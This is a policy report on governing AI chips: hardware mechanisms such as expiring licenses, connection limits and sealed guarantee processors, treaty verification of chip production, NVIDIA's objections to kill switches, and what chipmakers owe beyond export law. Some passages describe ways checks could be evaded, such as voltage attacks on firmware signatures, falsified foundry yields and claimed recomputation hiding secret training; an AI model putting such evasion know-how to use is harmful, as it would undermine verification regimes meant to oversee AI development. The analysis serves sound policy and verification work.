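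On balance, the case for a requirement is fairly strong, because the checks cost little compared with the chips and would make large-scale smuggling harder to hide. Honest buyers could also benefit, since BIS could approve license applications faster for data centers that regularly prove where their chips are. A manager at one server company with a hub in Malaysia told Martin that his firm would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approved.

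Faster approval should still depend on other checks, because the Malaysian company could keep all 2,000 chips where it promised and pass every location test while renting the whole data center to a developer in Beijing.

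## Should chips be built to limit or prove what they compute?

Engineers have proposed chip features that would go further than location checks. Some would let an owner prove how it used a chip, and others would stop the chip from doing certain work. The first kind makes more sense to develop now, because it could support an international agreement on AI training and avoids most of the dangers NVIDIA sees in kill switches. Neither kind is ready to withstand a government that wants to cheat.

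### Four ways to build rules into hardware

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. The table covers four of the main proposals. Most of the time estimates come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and count from 2025.

| Mechanism | What the chipmaker changes | Time needed | Main weakness |
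|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licenses | Firmware, or small circuits across the chip | About 1 year for firmware; 1.5–4 years for circuits, plus about 4 to spread | An owner can physically attack the license check |
| Connection limits | The chip's links (or the operator changes its network) | 3–5 years for chips; 1–2 for networks | Newer training methods need less communication |
| Secure enclosures (FlexHEG) | Adds a second processor and a tamper-proof case | 2–5 years | No one has shown that the case would stop a state |
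| Signed training records | Firmware that signs snapshots of the work | Under 1 year to keep records; at least 2 to check them securely | Checking them can expose secret code |

### Licenses that expire

A regulator would issue each chip a signed license for a certain amount of computing. The chip would check the signature, count down its allowance as it worked, and slow or stop at zero. The owner could load the license by hand, so the chip wouldn't need an internet connection. A 2024 RAND study, which Ansari summarizes, proposed that an unlicensed chip run at 1% of its normal performance. The study compared this to an Intel product that unlocks features of a processor the customer already has.

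NVIDIA could probably add a basic license check to existing chips through a firmware update. The H100 runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so an owner couldn't simply delete the check. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) warns that an attacker can sometimes make a chip accept unsigned firmware by changing its voltage at the exact moment it checks the signature.

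A tougher design would spread thousands of small license-checking circuits across a new chip, each controlling some essential function, so an attacker would have to defeat many circuits instead of one. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

A license limits how much a chip computes, but not what it computes, so a regulator deciding whether to renew the license would still need evidence of how the owner had used the chip.

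### Limits on connections between chips

Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, while a few dozen can run a finished model. The RAND study therefore proposed letting each chip communicate quickly with only a fixed set of others, often called a pod. One proposal would limit traffic outside the pod to 1 gigabyte per second, compared with 900 gigabytes per second for an H200's links to its neighbors.

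Suppose several pods, each with a single outside link of that speed, are training a model with 100 billion parameters. After each training step, a pod has to share an update for every parameter. At two bytes each, the updates total 200 gigabytes and take 200 seconds to send. A pod that only generates text for users could send a million words a second using about 1% of the link.

Data center operators could impose such limits with ordinary networking equipment, and inspectors could check the cables and leave cameras in place. Limits built into the chip would be harder to undo, but Ansari rates them as speculative.

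But developers are learning to train with less communication. If the pods in our example shared updates only once every 500 steps, the delay would average 0.4 seconds a step. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The largest models are much bigger, so connection limits could still slow their training, but an agreement shouldn't rely on these limits alone. The limits would also interfere with some permitted uses, such as generating video.

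### A second processor in a sealed case

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The chipmaker would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small "guarantee processor". Data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could check it against agreed rules and sign a statement such as "this model took fewer than 10^24 operations to train". The developer could give an inspector the statement without revealing the model.

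If someone opened the case, sensors would trigger a circuit that erased the signing keys and could also blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that the rules could be updated only with the approval of a chosen party, ranging from the chip's owner to a majority of several governments.

Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip would give the best security, but it would need a lot of help from NVIDIA or AMD. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designers would take one to four years to add it and that older chips would stay useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A faster option is to put it in the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data center. Other companies can make these cards, and Amazon already uses its own in some NVIDIA systems.

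The protective case is the hardest part. In April 2025, only four devices on the market had the top rating for physical security under the US government's main standard for cryptographic hardware. AI chips are difficult to seal in the same way because they give off so much heat. The processor would also be unable to detect a user's intentions. If a model searches software for security flaws, the computation looks the same whether the user plans to fix them or exploit them.

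*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends working on licenses and connection limits alongside FlexHEG, which seems sensible given how long FlexHEG could take.

### Records that an inspector can check

A developer could also prove what it did by keeping records that someone else can test. During training, the chips would regularly save snapshots of the model and sign a short fingerprint of each one. The developer would record its code, its data and the random numbers it used. An inspector could pick a stretch of training, rerun it from one snapshot to the next and check whether the result matched the record.

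The inspector could rerun only a random sample of the work. If a record has 1,000 stretches and 50 are false, rerunning 60 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding a false one and takes 6% of the original computing.

Accurate records of declared work don't rule out secret work, so inspectors would also compare the total computing declared with what the chips could have done. A data center with 2,000 H200s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed can do about 2 × 10^24 operations a month. If inspectors can account for 90% of that, the remaining 10% would take about five months to add up to 10^24 operations. But chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A training run that needs 10^25 operations without repeats might use 1.5 × 10^25 with them. A dishonest developer could claim repeats that never happened and use the time for something else.

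The developer would also have to trust the place where the inspector reruns its code. NVIDIA's chips already combine remote attestation with a protected mode that hides some work from the machine's operator. As of April 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, this didn't work across several servers, and the largest training runs use thousands of chips.

Cryptographic proofs could eventually show that a computation was correct without anyone rerunning it. They still require too much computation for large models, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists seven problems that researchers need to solve first. Proving which finished model produced an answer is easier. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that companies could meet a requirement to do this within two to three years by adapting existing systems.

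### What would an international agreement need from chipmakers?

Interest in these tools grew in July 2026, when employees of AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could slow automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains that a company or country that slows down alone may be overtaken, so each needs a way to check that the others have slowed down too. Fortune (2026) notes that some experts want a deal like those on nuclear arms.

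The most detailed draft comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. This is very strict, since DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 to train its V3 model in 2024. The treaty would affect chipmakers in several ways:

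- Within 120 days, governments would register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, with locations and serial numbers where available. Chipmakers' sales records would help find them.
- Inspectors would follow new chips from the memory and logic factories to the data center. Factories that couldn't be monitored would have to stop making AI chips.
- Anyone moving AI chips would need approval and would have to give 14 days' notice.
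- Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds that inspectors might need to check that new chips contain whatever governance features the parties had agreed on.

Arms control offers some precedent. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could monitor the gates of former missile factories for 13 years. Chips are much smaller than missiles, but few factories can make them. A chip register would also be useful to governments that don't accept the institute's limits, because a milder agreement to pace AI development would need one too.

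### From wafers to chips

Inspectors could compare the number of wafers a foundry starts with the number of chips that come out. The difficulty is yield, the share of dies that work. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) puts 72 dies of the H100's size on one wafer, and the H200's die is the same size. Suppose a foundry starts 10,000 wafers of H200s, reports a yield of 60% when the true figure is 65%, and 95% of the chips survive packaging. All three percentages are invented for the example.

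| | Reported | True | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies printed | 720,000 | 720,000 | 0 |
| Working dies | 432,000 | 468,000 | 36,000 |
| Rejected dies | 288,000 | 252,000 | 36,000 |
| Memory stacks used (six per working die) | 2,592,000 | 2,808,000 | 216,000 |
| Finished chips | 410,400 | 444,600 | 34,200 |

Inspectors who see only the wafer count and the finished chips would find the foundry's report consistent and miss the 34,200 hidden chips. They could also be wrong about an honest foundry. If a faulty machine lowered its yield from 65% to 60%, inspectors who expected 65% would accuse it of hiding 34,200 chips it never made.

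The other rows show how to tell the two cases apart. A cheating foundry would need 216,000 more memory stacks than its report implies, and SK hynix, Samsung or Micron would have a record of delivering them. It would also be short 36,000 rejected dies. If it covered the shortfall with blank silicon, one in eight of the rejects would be fake, and testing 50 at random would almost certainly find one.

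*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests further checks, such as putting instruments on the machines and monitoring what the factory buys and what leaves it. Inspectors would also need the test results for each die, because designers often switch off a die's faulty parts and sell the rest as a weaker chip. A wafer takes months to process, so inspectors would have to follow each batch rather than compare monthly totals.

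Small errors in yield matter at NVIDIA's scale. Epoch AI expects 5.9 million AI chips from the company in 2026. At a yield of about 60%, an error of one percentage point would amount to almost 100,000 chips.

### Finding the chips that already exist

A treaty would also have to cover chips sold before it took effect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which Epoch AI traced to the companies that own them. The paper estimates that researchers could trace most of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

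Satellites can help find large data centers. A data center with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found all the data centers above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. A group of 100 H100s fits in a shipping container and looks ordinary from above. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking new chips is feasible, but that finding hidden ones gets much harder as the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model falls.

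Chipmakers' sales records are most useful for finding smaller data centers, which satellites may miss. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) expects a census based on these records to find most chips, because a few large companies own the majority. It also warns that a government could make its companies falsify their records. Records that no one has falsified can still be wrong. The 50,000 chips missing from NVIDIA's count for Megaspeed could fill five data centers near the smallest size that satellites can reliably find.

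Governments could start verifying AI agreements before the hardware is perfect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely separate ways to check compliance. Three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies, and could begin fairly soon. The other three use chip features or monitoring devices that a determined state could probably still get around. In the first years, employees of TSMC or NVIDIA who could safely report a secret shipment might therefore be more useful than a new chip feature.

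### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

In August 2025, days after China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors, the company published a statement against building controls into chips. David Reber Jr., NVIDIA's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, wrote it, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

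NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who learned to trigger it could shut down chips in hospitals or air traffic systems. It would create a single point of failure, whereas good security uses several layers of protection. The statement compares a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the buyer's parking brake, and argues that customers would stop trusting American technology if they thought someone else could turn it off.

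Its historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages it encrypted. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it, and few people wanted to buy it.

### Are open features different from secret ones?

Much of NVIDIA's argument concerns features that work "without user knowledge and consent". The company accepts optional software that the user controls, such as its own Fleet Intelligence tool, which reports on chips. A signed training record that the owner can read before sharing is much closer to Fleet Intelligence than to a backdoor. If a government required such records, owners would have less choice about sharing them but would still know what the records contained.

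The FlexHEG proposal, published four months before NVIDIA's statement, also tries to avoid the dangers of a secret switch. It would let outsiders inspect both the hardware and the code. It would also keep the circuit that disables a chip after tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger the circuit remotely. The proposal notes that a version that only verifies claims can't be used to shut anything down.

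A rule could also cover only data center AI chips. Many of the products NVIDIA lists, such as CT scanners and game consoles, don't need those chips, so most of them would be unaffected. And NVIDIA's chips already have something like a single point of failure, because they accept any firmware signed with the company's key, and anyone who stole that key could do a lot of damage.

But a published feature can contain mistakes, and the people it is meant to control have the most reason to look for them. The government announced the Clipper Chip publicly, and it still failed. One of its flaws let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access.

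NVIDIA's objection is strongest against licenses that a remote authority has to renew. If the licensing office went offline for longer than a license lasted, legitimate customers' chips would stop working along with smuggled ones. Longer licenses would make customers less dependent on the office, but they would also give smugglers more time to use stolen chips, up to a year with a one-year license.

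Foreign buyers also have a political reason to object. If a country's data centers needed regular approval from Washington, the United States could shut them down in a dispute. Sharing the decision among several governments would help, but they would have to decide who gets a veto. Any one government could stop the chips if renewals required unanimous approval, or protect a violator if disabling a chip did.

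For now, governments should therefore ask chipmakers for features that let owners prove what their chips compute, and leave out remote shutdown until outside experts have spent years trying to break it. CNAS (2024) suggested that the Commerce Department publish a list of security features and promise not to apply new export restrictions to chips that have them. NVIDIA and AMD would then have a commercial reason to add the features. The promise should expire if someone breaks them, or the government would have to keep exempting chips whose proofs are no longer reliable.

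## Do chipmakers owe more than the law requires?

US export law leaves many sales to a chipmaker's judgment. Suppose a security company orders 50 servers, containing 400 NVIDIA H200s, to run face recognition for the police. The company is in a country where AI chips need no license, it has no Chinese parent, and nobody involved is on a restricted-party list. The law lets NVIDIA supply the chips or refuse.

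### The case for leaving it to governments

In his December 2026 statement to the Senate, Huang said that "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully." There are good reasons for this view. Governments have intelligence agencies, and they can weigh a sale against alliances, trade and the risk of war. Voters can also remove them. A government's rule binds every seller, so a buyer can't take its order from NVIDIA to AMD. If NVIDIA turned down the police of a friendly country because its managers disliked that country's government, it would be conducting its own foreign policy, possibly against Washington's.

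Full compliance is also more demanding than it sounds. The EAR already require a seller to look into red flags, and an accurate count of Megaspeed's chips would have helped NVIDIA both obey the law and satisfy its critics.

But the argument assumes that officials have the facts they need. Often the company knows more, and officials can be misled if its figures are wrong, as NVIDIA's were for Megaspeed. A company that wants the government to decide therefore has to tell officials what it knows, including facts that might lead to tighter rules. This duty follows from Huang's position, though the EAR impose only part of it.

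Huang also told the senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics." One weakness of leaving security to the government is that managers can stop thinking about it.

### Four reasons to expect more

People who think chipmakers owe more usually argue that the company can foresee the harm, can prevent it when others can't, profits from the sale, or knows things that regulators don't. These reasons apply quite differently along the supply chain.

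| Ground | Chip designer | Foundry | Toolmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable harm | Strong if it knows the end user | Strong only for odd orders, such as Sophgo's | Weak, because one machine serves many customers for decades |
| Ability to prevent it | Can refuse the buyer and withhold support | Can refuse a design that few others could make | Can withhold machines and repairs, with no substitute for EUV |
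| Profit | High margin on each chip | Payment per wafer, whoever uses the chips | About a fifth of ASML's machine sales go to China |
| Special knowledge | Orders across all its server makers | The full layout and the size of the order | What its engineers see inside fabs |

Profit is the weakest of the four grounds for responsibility, because every seller profits from its sales. It mainly shows which companies can afford better checks. ASML has the greatest ability to prevent harm, but it is also the furthest from any particular victim. A chip designer that knows its end user has the clearest responsibility, because it can foresee the harm and do something about it.

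American politicians tend to appeal to a fifth ground, loyalty. According to Hendrix, Tim Scott told Huang at the hearing that "success does not immunize you from responsibility" and called allegiance to the country non-negotiable. Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of boosting profits at the expense of national security. Loyalty gives NVIDIA a reason not to strengthen China's military, but no reason to refuse to sell to an American ally's police, however they treat their own citizens.

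### Causing harm, contributing to it or being linked to it

The best-known standard for what companies owe beyond the law is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles* on business and human rights. The UN Human Rights Council, which then included both the United States and China, endorsed them unanimously in 2011. The *Guiding Principles* ask companies to respect human rights "over and above compliance with national laws" and to carry out due diligence. This means looking for possible harm, acting on what they find, checking whether those actions worked and telling the public what they did.

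John Ruggie, the principles' main author, explained in a letter that a company's responsibility depends on whether it causes a harm, contributes to it, or is linked to it without contributing (Ruggie (2016)). A company that causes harm should stop. One that contributes should end its contribution and use its leverage over the others involved. Both should help repair the damage. A company that is only linked to the harm, through a customer or supplier, should use whatever leverage it has but doesn't have to compensate anyone.

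The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, applied the same scheme to AI in 2026. Its guidance has the support of all its members, 17 other governments and the EU, according to the OECD's *Responsible AI guidance compass for businesses*. The guidance lists "semiconductor manufacturers and distributors" among the suppliers it covers, which plainly includes NVIDIA and TSMC, but it doesn't mention the companies that make chipmaking machines. It is voluntary, and the OECD says that obeying domestic law comes first. Anyone can file a complaint under the OECD's broader guidelines for multinationals with a national contact point. This government office mediates and publishes a final statement, but it can't impose a fine.

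### The police order

Suppose the police use the new system to identify people who attended a peaceful protest, and then jail them. The police have caused the harm. The security company that built the system has contributed to it. NVIDIA's position depends on what it knew and did:

| What NVIDIA did | Its likely part in the harm | What the UN principles ask of it |
|---|---|---|
| Sold the chips after proper checks found nothing | Linked | Use its leverage |
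| Sold them despite reports that these police had jailed protesters this way before | Probably contributed | Stop, use its leverage and help repair the harm |
| Found out after the sale and kept supplying chips and support | Linked at first, contributing in time | Press for change, then stop if nothing improves |

The second row is debatable. The OECD says a contribution must be substantial, and gives the example of a company that sells worker-monitoring software to an employer, who uses it to break up a union. The seller contributed because the software lacked safeguards and was likely to do harm when used as intended, and because the buyer had a bad record. An H200 isn't designed for surveillance, so only the buyer's record counts against NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's engineers had also helped tune the face-matching software, its contribution would be much harder to deny.

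NVIDIA has most of its leverage before delivery. It can ask what the system is for, require the security company to accept limits on its use, and make later orders depend on compliance. After delivery it can withhold updates and replacements, but the 400 chips will keep working for years.

TSMC can do much less. It prints the same die for every H200, and this order would take about ten wafers out of many thousands. TSMC is linked to the arrests only through NVIDIA and can't tell which dies the police will get. Its position would change if a designer asked it to make a chip specifically for that police force's cameras. ASML is even further removed, and could do almost nothing in this case except stop supplying TSMC, which would be absurd.

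In 2020 The New York Times reported that a computing center in Urumqi, in China's Xinjiang region, used Intel and NVIDIA chips to process police surveillance footage. Both companies said they had been unaware of any misuse. If that is true, they were linked to the harm when they sold the chips, but the report gave them a reason to examine the next such order more closely.

### Chips for an army

The law already requires most of what chipmakers should do to keep their chips from a rival's army. BIS has warned that advanced chips used to train AI models could support military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction in countries such as China, and a seller that knows of such a use may need a license (Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related to Artificial Intelligence*).

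The UN principles matter more when the army belongs to an ally. Ordinary defense work doesn't violate anyone's rights, so the principles give NVIDIA no reason to refuse all military customers. Under them, though, companies should respect the laws of war. If NVIDIA had credible evidence that an ally was using its chips to select civilian targets, it should stop supplying the chips under the principles, even if Washington had approved the sale, whereas Huang's view leads to the opposite conclusion.

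An export can also break US law without obviously harming anyone's rights, as when someone smuggles H200s to a Chinese company that makes translation software. Human rights due diligence is therefore a poor substitute for export compliance.

### What banks and reactor builders do

Banks are the usual model for checking customers, and a chipmaker could afford similar checks. The OECD suggests that AI companies flag high-risk sales for closer review, possibly as part of their existing export control process, and consider responsible conduct when rewarding sales staff.

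But the comparison with banks fails in a few places. NVIDIA can't freeze a server in a warehouse the way a bank can freeze an account. American law protects banks from being sued over the suspicions they report, but a chip seller that volunteers a report may not have the same protection. Banks also sometimes drop whole groups of customers because checking them costs too much, but there are thousands of banks, so those customers can usually find another. A data center company that NVIDIA dropped would have few other suppliers.

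The market for nuclear reactors is more similar, with few sellers, large orders and a risk of military use. In September 2011, after about three years of talks, the main exporters agreed on a common code, announced in the Carnegie Endowment's *World's leading nuclear power companies adopt principles of conduct* (2011). The code is voluntary and creates no legal duty. In the version by Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters (2015), before signing a contract, a seller has to make "a reasonable judgment" that the customer's country has, or will have, proper laws on safety, security and waste. Sellers also promise to design plants that make it harder to divert material for weapons.

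The code leaves most decisions about weapons to governments. A seller with serious concerns about its equipment tells its own government and, where appropriate, the other sellers, then follows its government's instructions. Under a chip version, the server maker that turned down our Malaysian company would warn BIS and perhaps other server makers. That would go well beyond the EAR without letting any company set policy.

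Reactors are much easier to control than chips, though. The customer is normally a state or a state-supervised company, and nobody can move a finished plant to another country. International inspectors check nuclear material independently, whereas NVIDIA often depends on its own inspections.

The nuclear code also had no Chinese signatories, although China had already built reactors in Pakistan. World Nuclear News' *Reactor vendors sign up to code* said that the nine signatories included every current exporter, but Westinghouse, one of the nine, listed their home countries as Canada, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Huawei would probably stay out of a chip code too.

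Warning competitors about a buyer could also look like an illegal boycott. The OECD thinks responsible joint efforts will usually be legal, and advises companies to work openly and to ask competition authorities when in doubt. A company would avoid most of this problem by reporting the buyer to BIS, which could then warn the others.

### What NVIDIA has promised

NVIDIA already endorses the UN principles. Its *Human Rights Policy* covers "product design and sales," so it applies to customers as well as to the factories that supply NVIDIA. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US corporate human rights index* (2025), a board committee oversees the policy, NVIDIA trains its sales staff on it, and outsiders can report concerns to an independently run hotline.

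The details are mostly about suppliers. NVIDIA describes how it traces the tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold in its products, and how it has suppliers audited. The center found much less about customers. The only example it found of extra checks in war zones and other high-risk areas was NVIDIA's work on minerals. It found no evidence that NVIDIA consults the people its products affect. NVIDIA therefore seems to have disclosed more about its mineral sourcing than about how it decides who may buy its chips.

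NVIDIA also says it follows the voluntary AI safety commitments that the White House arranged in 2023. Those mostly cover how companies test and protect their own AI models, so they do little to settle whether NVIDIA should supply our security company. Its November 2026 promises on site visits and Fleet Intelligence are more relevant, but they concern smuggling, and Fleet Intelligence can't show whom a chip's owner is watching.

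### What chipmakers have lobbied for

The argument for leaving policy to the government also assumes that the company doesn't write the policy. NVIDIA's lobbying budget reached $4.9 million in 2025, seven times its 2024 level, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. That is still modest for a company of its size. Meta spent $26.29 million and Amazon $17.89 million. NVIDIA's total is about 6% of our Malaysian company's $80 million order. AMD spent $1.5 million in the third quarter of 2025, up from $1.1 million in the second, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

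Trade groups make it hard to see how much each chipmaker spends on lobbying. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* describes a nearly $10.5 million effort to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. NVIDIA's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped run it and helped direct lobbying at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he has long been a board member. The sum shouldn't be counted as NVIDIA's own spending, since the association represents many companies.

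Nvidia (2026) reported spending $1.29 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. Its filing listed the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Remote Access Security Act. American disclosure rules require a company to name the bills it lobbied on, but not to say whether it supported or opposed them.

NVIDIA's lobbying had its clearest result in December 2025, when Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called this a "massive lobbying win" for the company. But the White House also opposed the act, as Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* points out, so NVIDIA may not have been decisive. NVIDIA also faces well-funded companies with other interests, and by mid-2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were out-lobbying it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby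 Nvidia in Washington*.

Companies have a right to argue against a bill, and lawmakers need their expertise. Under the UN principles, lobbying need only fit the company's human rights commitments. But a chipmaker that helped shape a rule can't treat it as an independent judgment that settles what the company owes. It should at least publish its position on each bill and give lawmakers the same technical facts in public that it gives them in private. By Bill Foster's account, NVIDIA didn't do that on location checks.

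### Would someone else sell the chips?

If NVIDIA turns down the security company, AMD could take the order. This can happen even when the law forbids the sale, as it did when Seagate kept supplying Huawei after its competitors stopped, so a voluntary refusal would presumably be even less effective.

How much a chipmaker achieves by refusing to sell depends on how easily the buyer can find a substitute. Nobody can replace ASML's EUV machines, and few companies could take over a large order from TSMC. Huawei can't yet replace NVIDIA for large training runs. But face recognition runs well on a few hundred ordinary chips, and the police could buy weaker ones almost anywhere. Refusal is therefore least effective in cases like police face recognition, where the harm to particular people is easiest to see.

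A rival's willingness to sell to the police doesn't make NVIDIA's sale acceptable, because whether NVIDIA contributed to the arrests depends on what NVIDIA did. But it does affect what NVIDIA should try first. If the police can easily buy elsewhere, strict conditions on the sale might protect more people than a refusal, provided NVIDIA could tell whether the police were following them.

### Do directors have to take the money?

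Directors have considerable freedom to do more than the law requires. American courts rarely second-guess an honest, informed business decision, and directors can justify turning down a risky customer by pointing to the company's reputation or its relations with regulators. But they would face legal trouble if they openly ran the company with no regard for its shareholders, and they can't choose to break the law because it is profitable. Dutch law gives ASML's board even more freedom, because the board must consider employees and other stakeholders as well as shareholders.

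The money at stake is often small. At $27,000 each, the 400 H200s would bring in about $11 million, and while chips are scarce, NVIDIA can sell them to another buyer. Shareholders would have a more serious complaint if ASML gave up all its legal sales in China, which it expects to be worth several billion euros this year.

### Who gave them the right to refuse?

NVIDIA already refuses customers through its "no sell" list and its reported 51% revenue rule for foreign cloud companies, neither of which a legislature voted for. The choice is therefore whether such refusals follow a published standard or the company's private decisions.

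A chipmaker that refuses a sale over the jailing of protesters has a reasonable claim to legitimacy, because governments have agreed on the rights involved, but it has no such claim if it refuses because of an executive's opinion of a country's foreign policy. Many cases will fall between these, and in those a chipmaker would do better to give the government its evidence and ask for a decision.

Market concentration is the harder problem. NVIDIA can prevent harm because buyers have few alternatives, but for the same reason its mistakes would do serious damage. If it wrongly refused a university in Nairobi, the university might wait a year for comparable chips. A wrongful refusal by TSMC could put a young chip design company out of business. Chipmakers could also refuse buyers out of self-interest. NVIDIA has invested in some of the neoclouds that buy its chips, so it could refuse their competitors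 and cite caution as the reason.

A duty to investigate customers and report to the government carries little of this risk, because officials still make the final decision. A wider power to refuse customers needs safeguards, such as written criteria, reasons for each refusal, and someone outside the sales department who can hear an appeal. A company that BIS puts on the Entity List can petition to come off it, but NVIDIA has published no such procedure for its own list.
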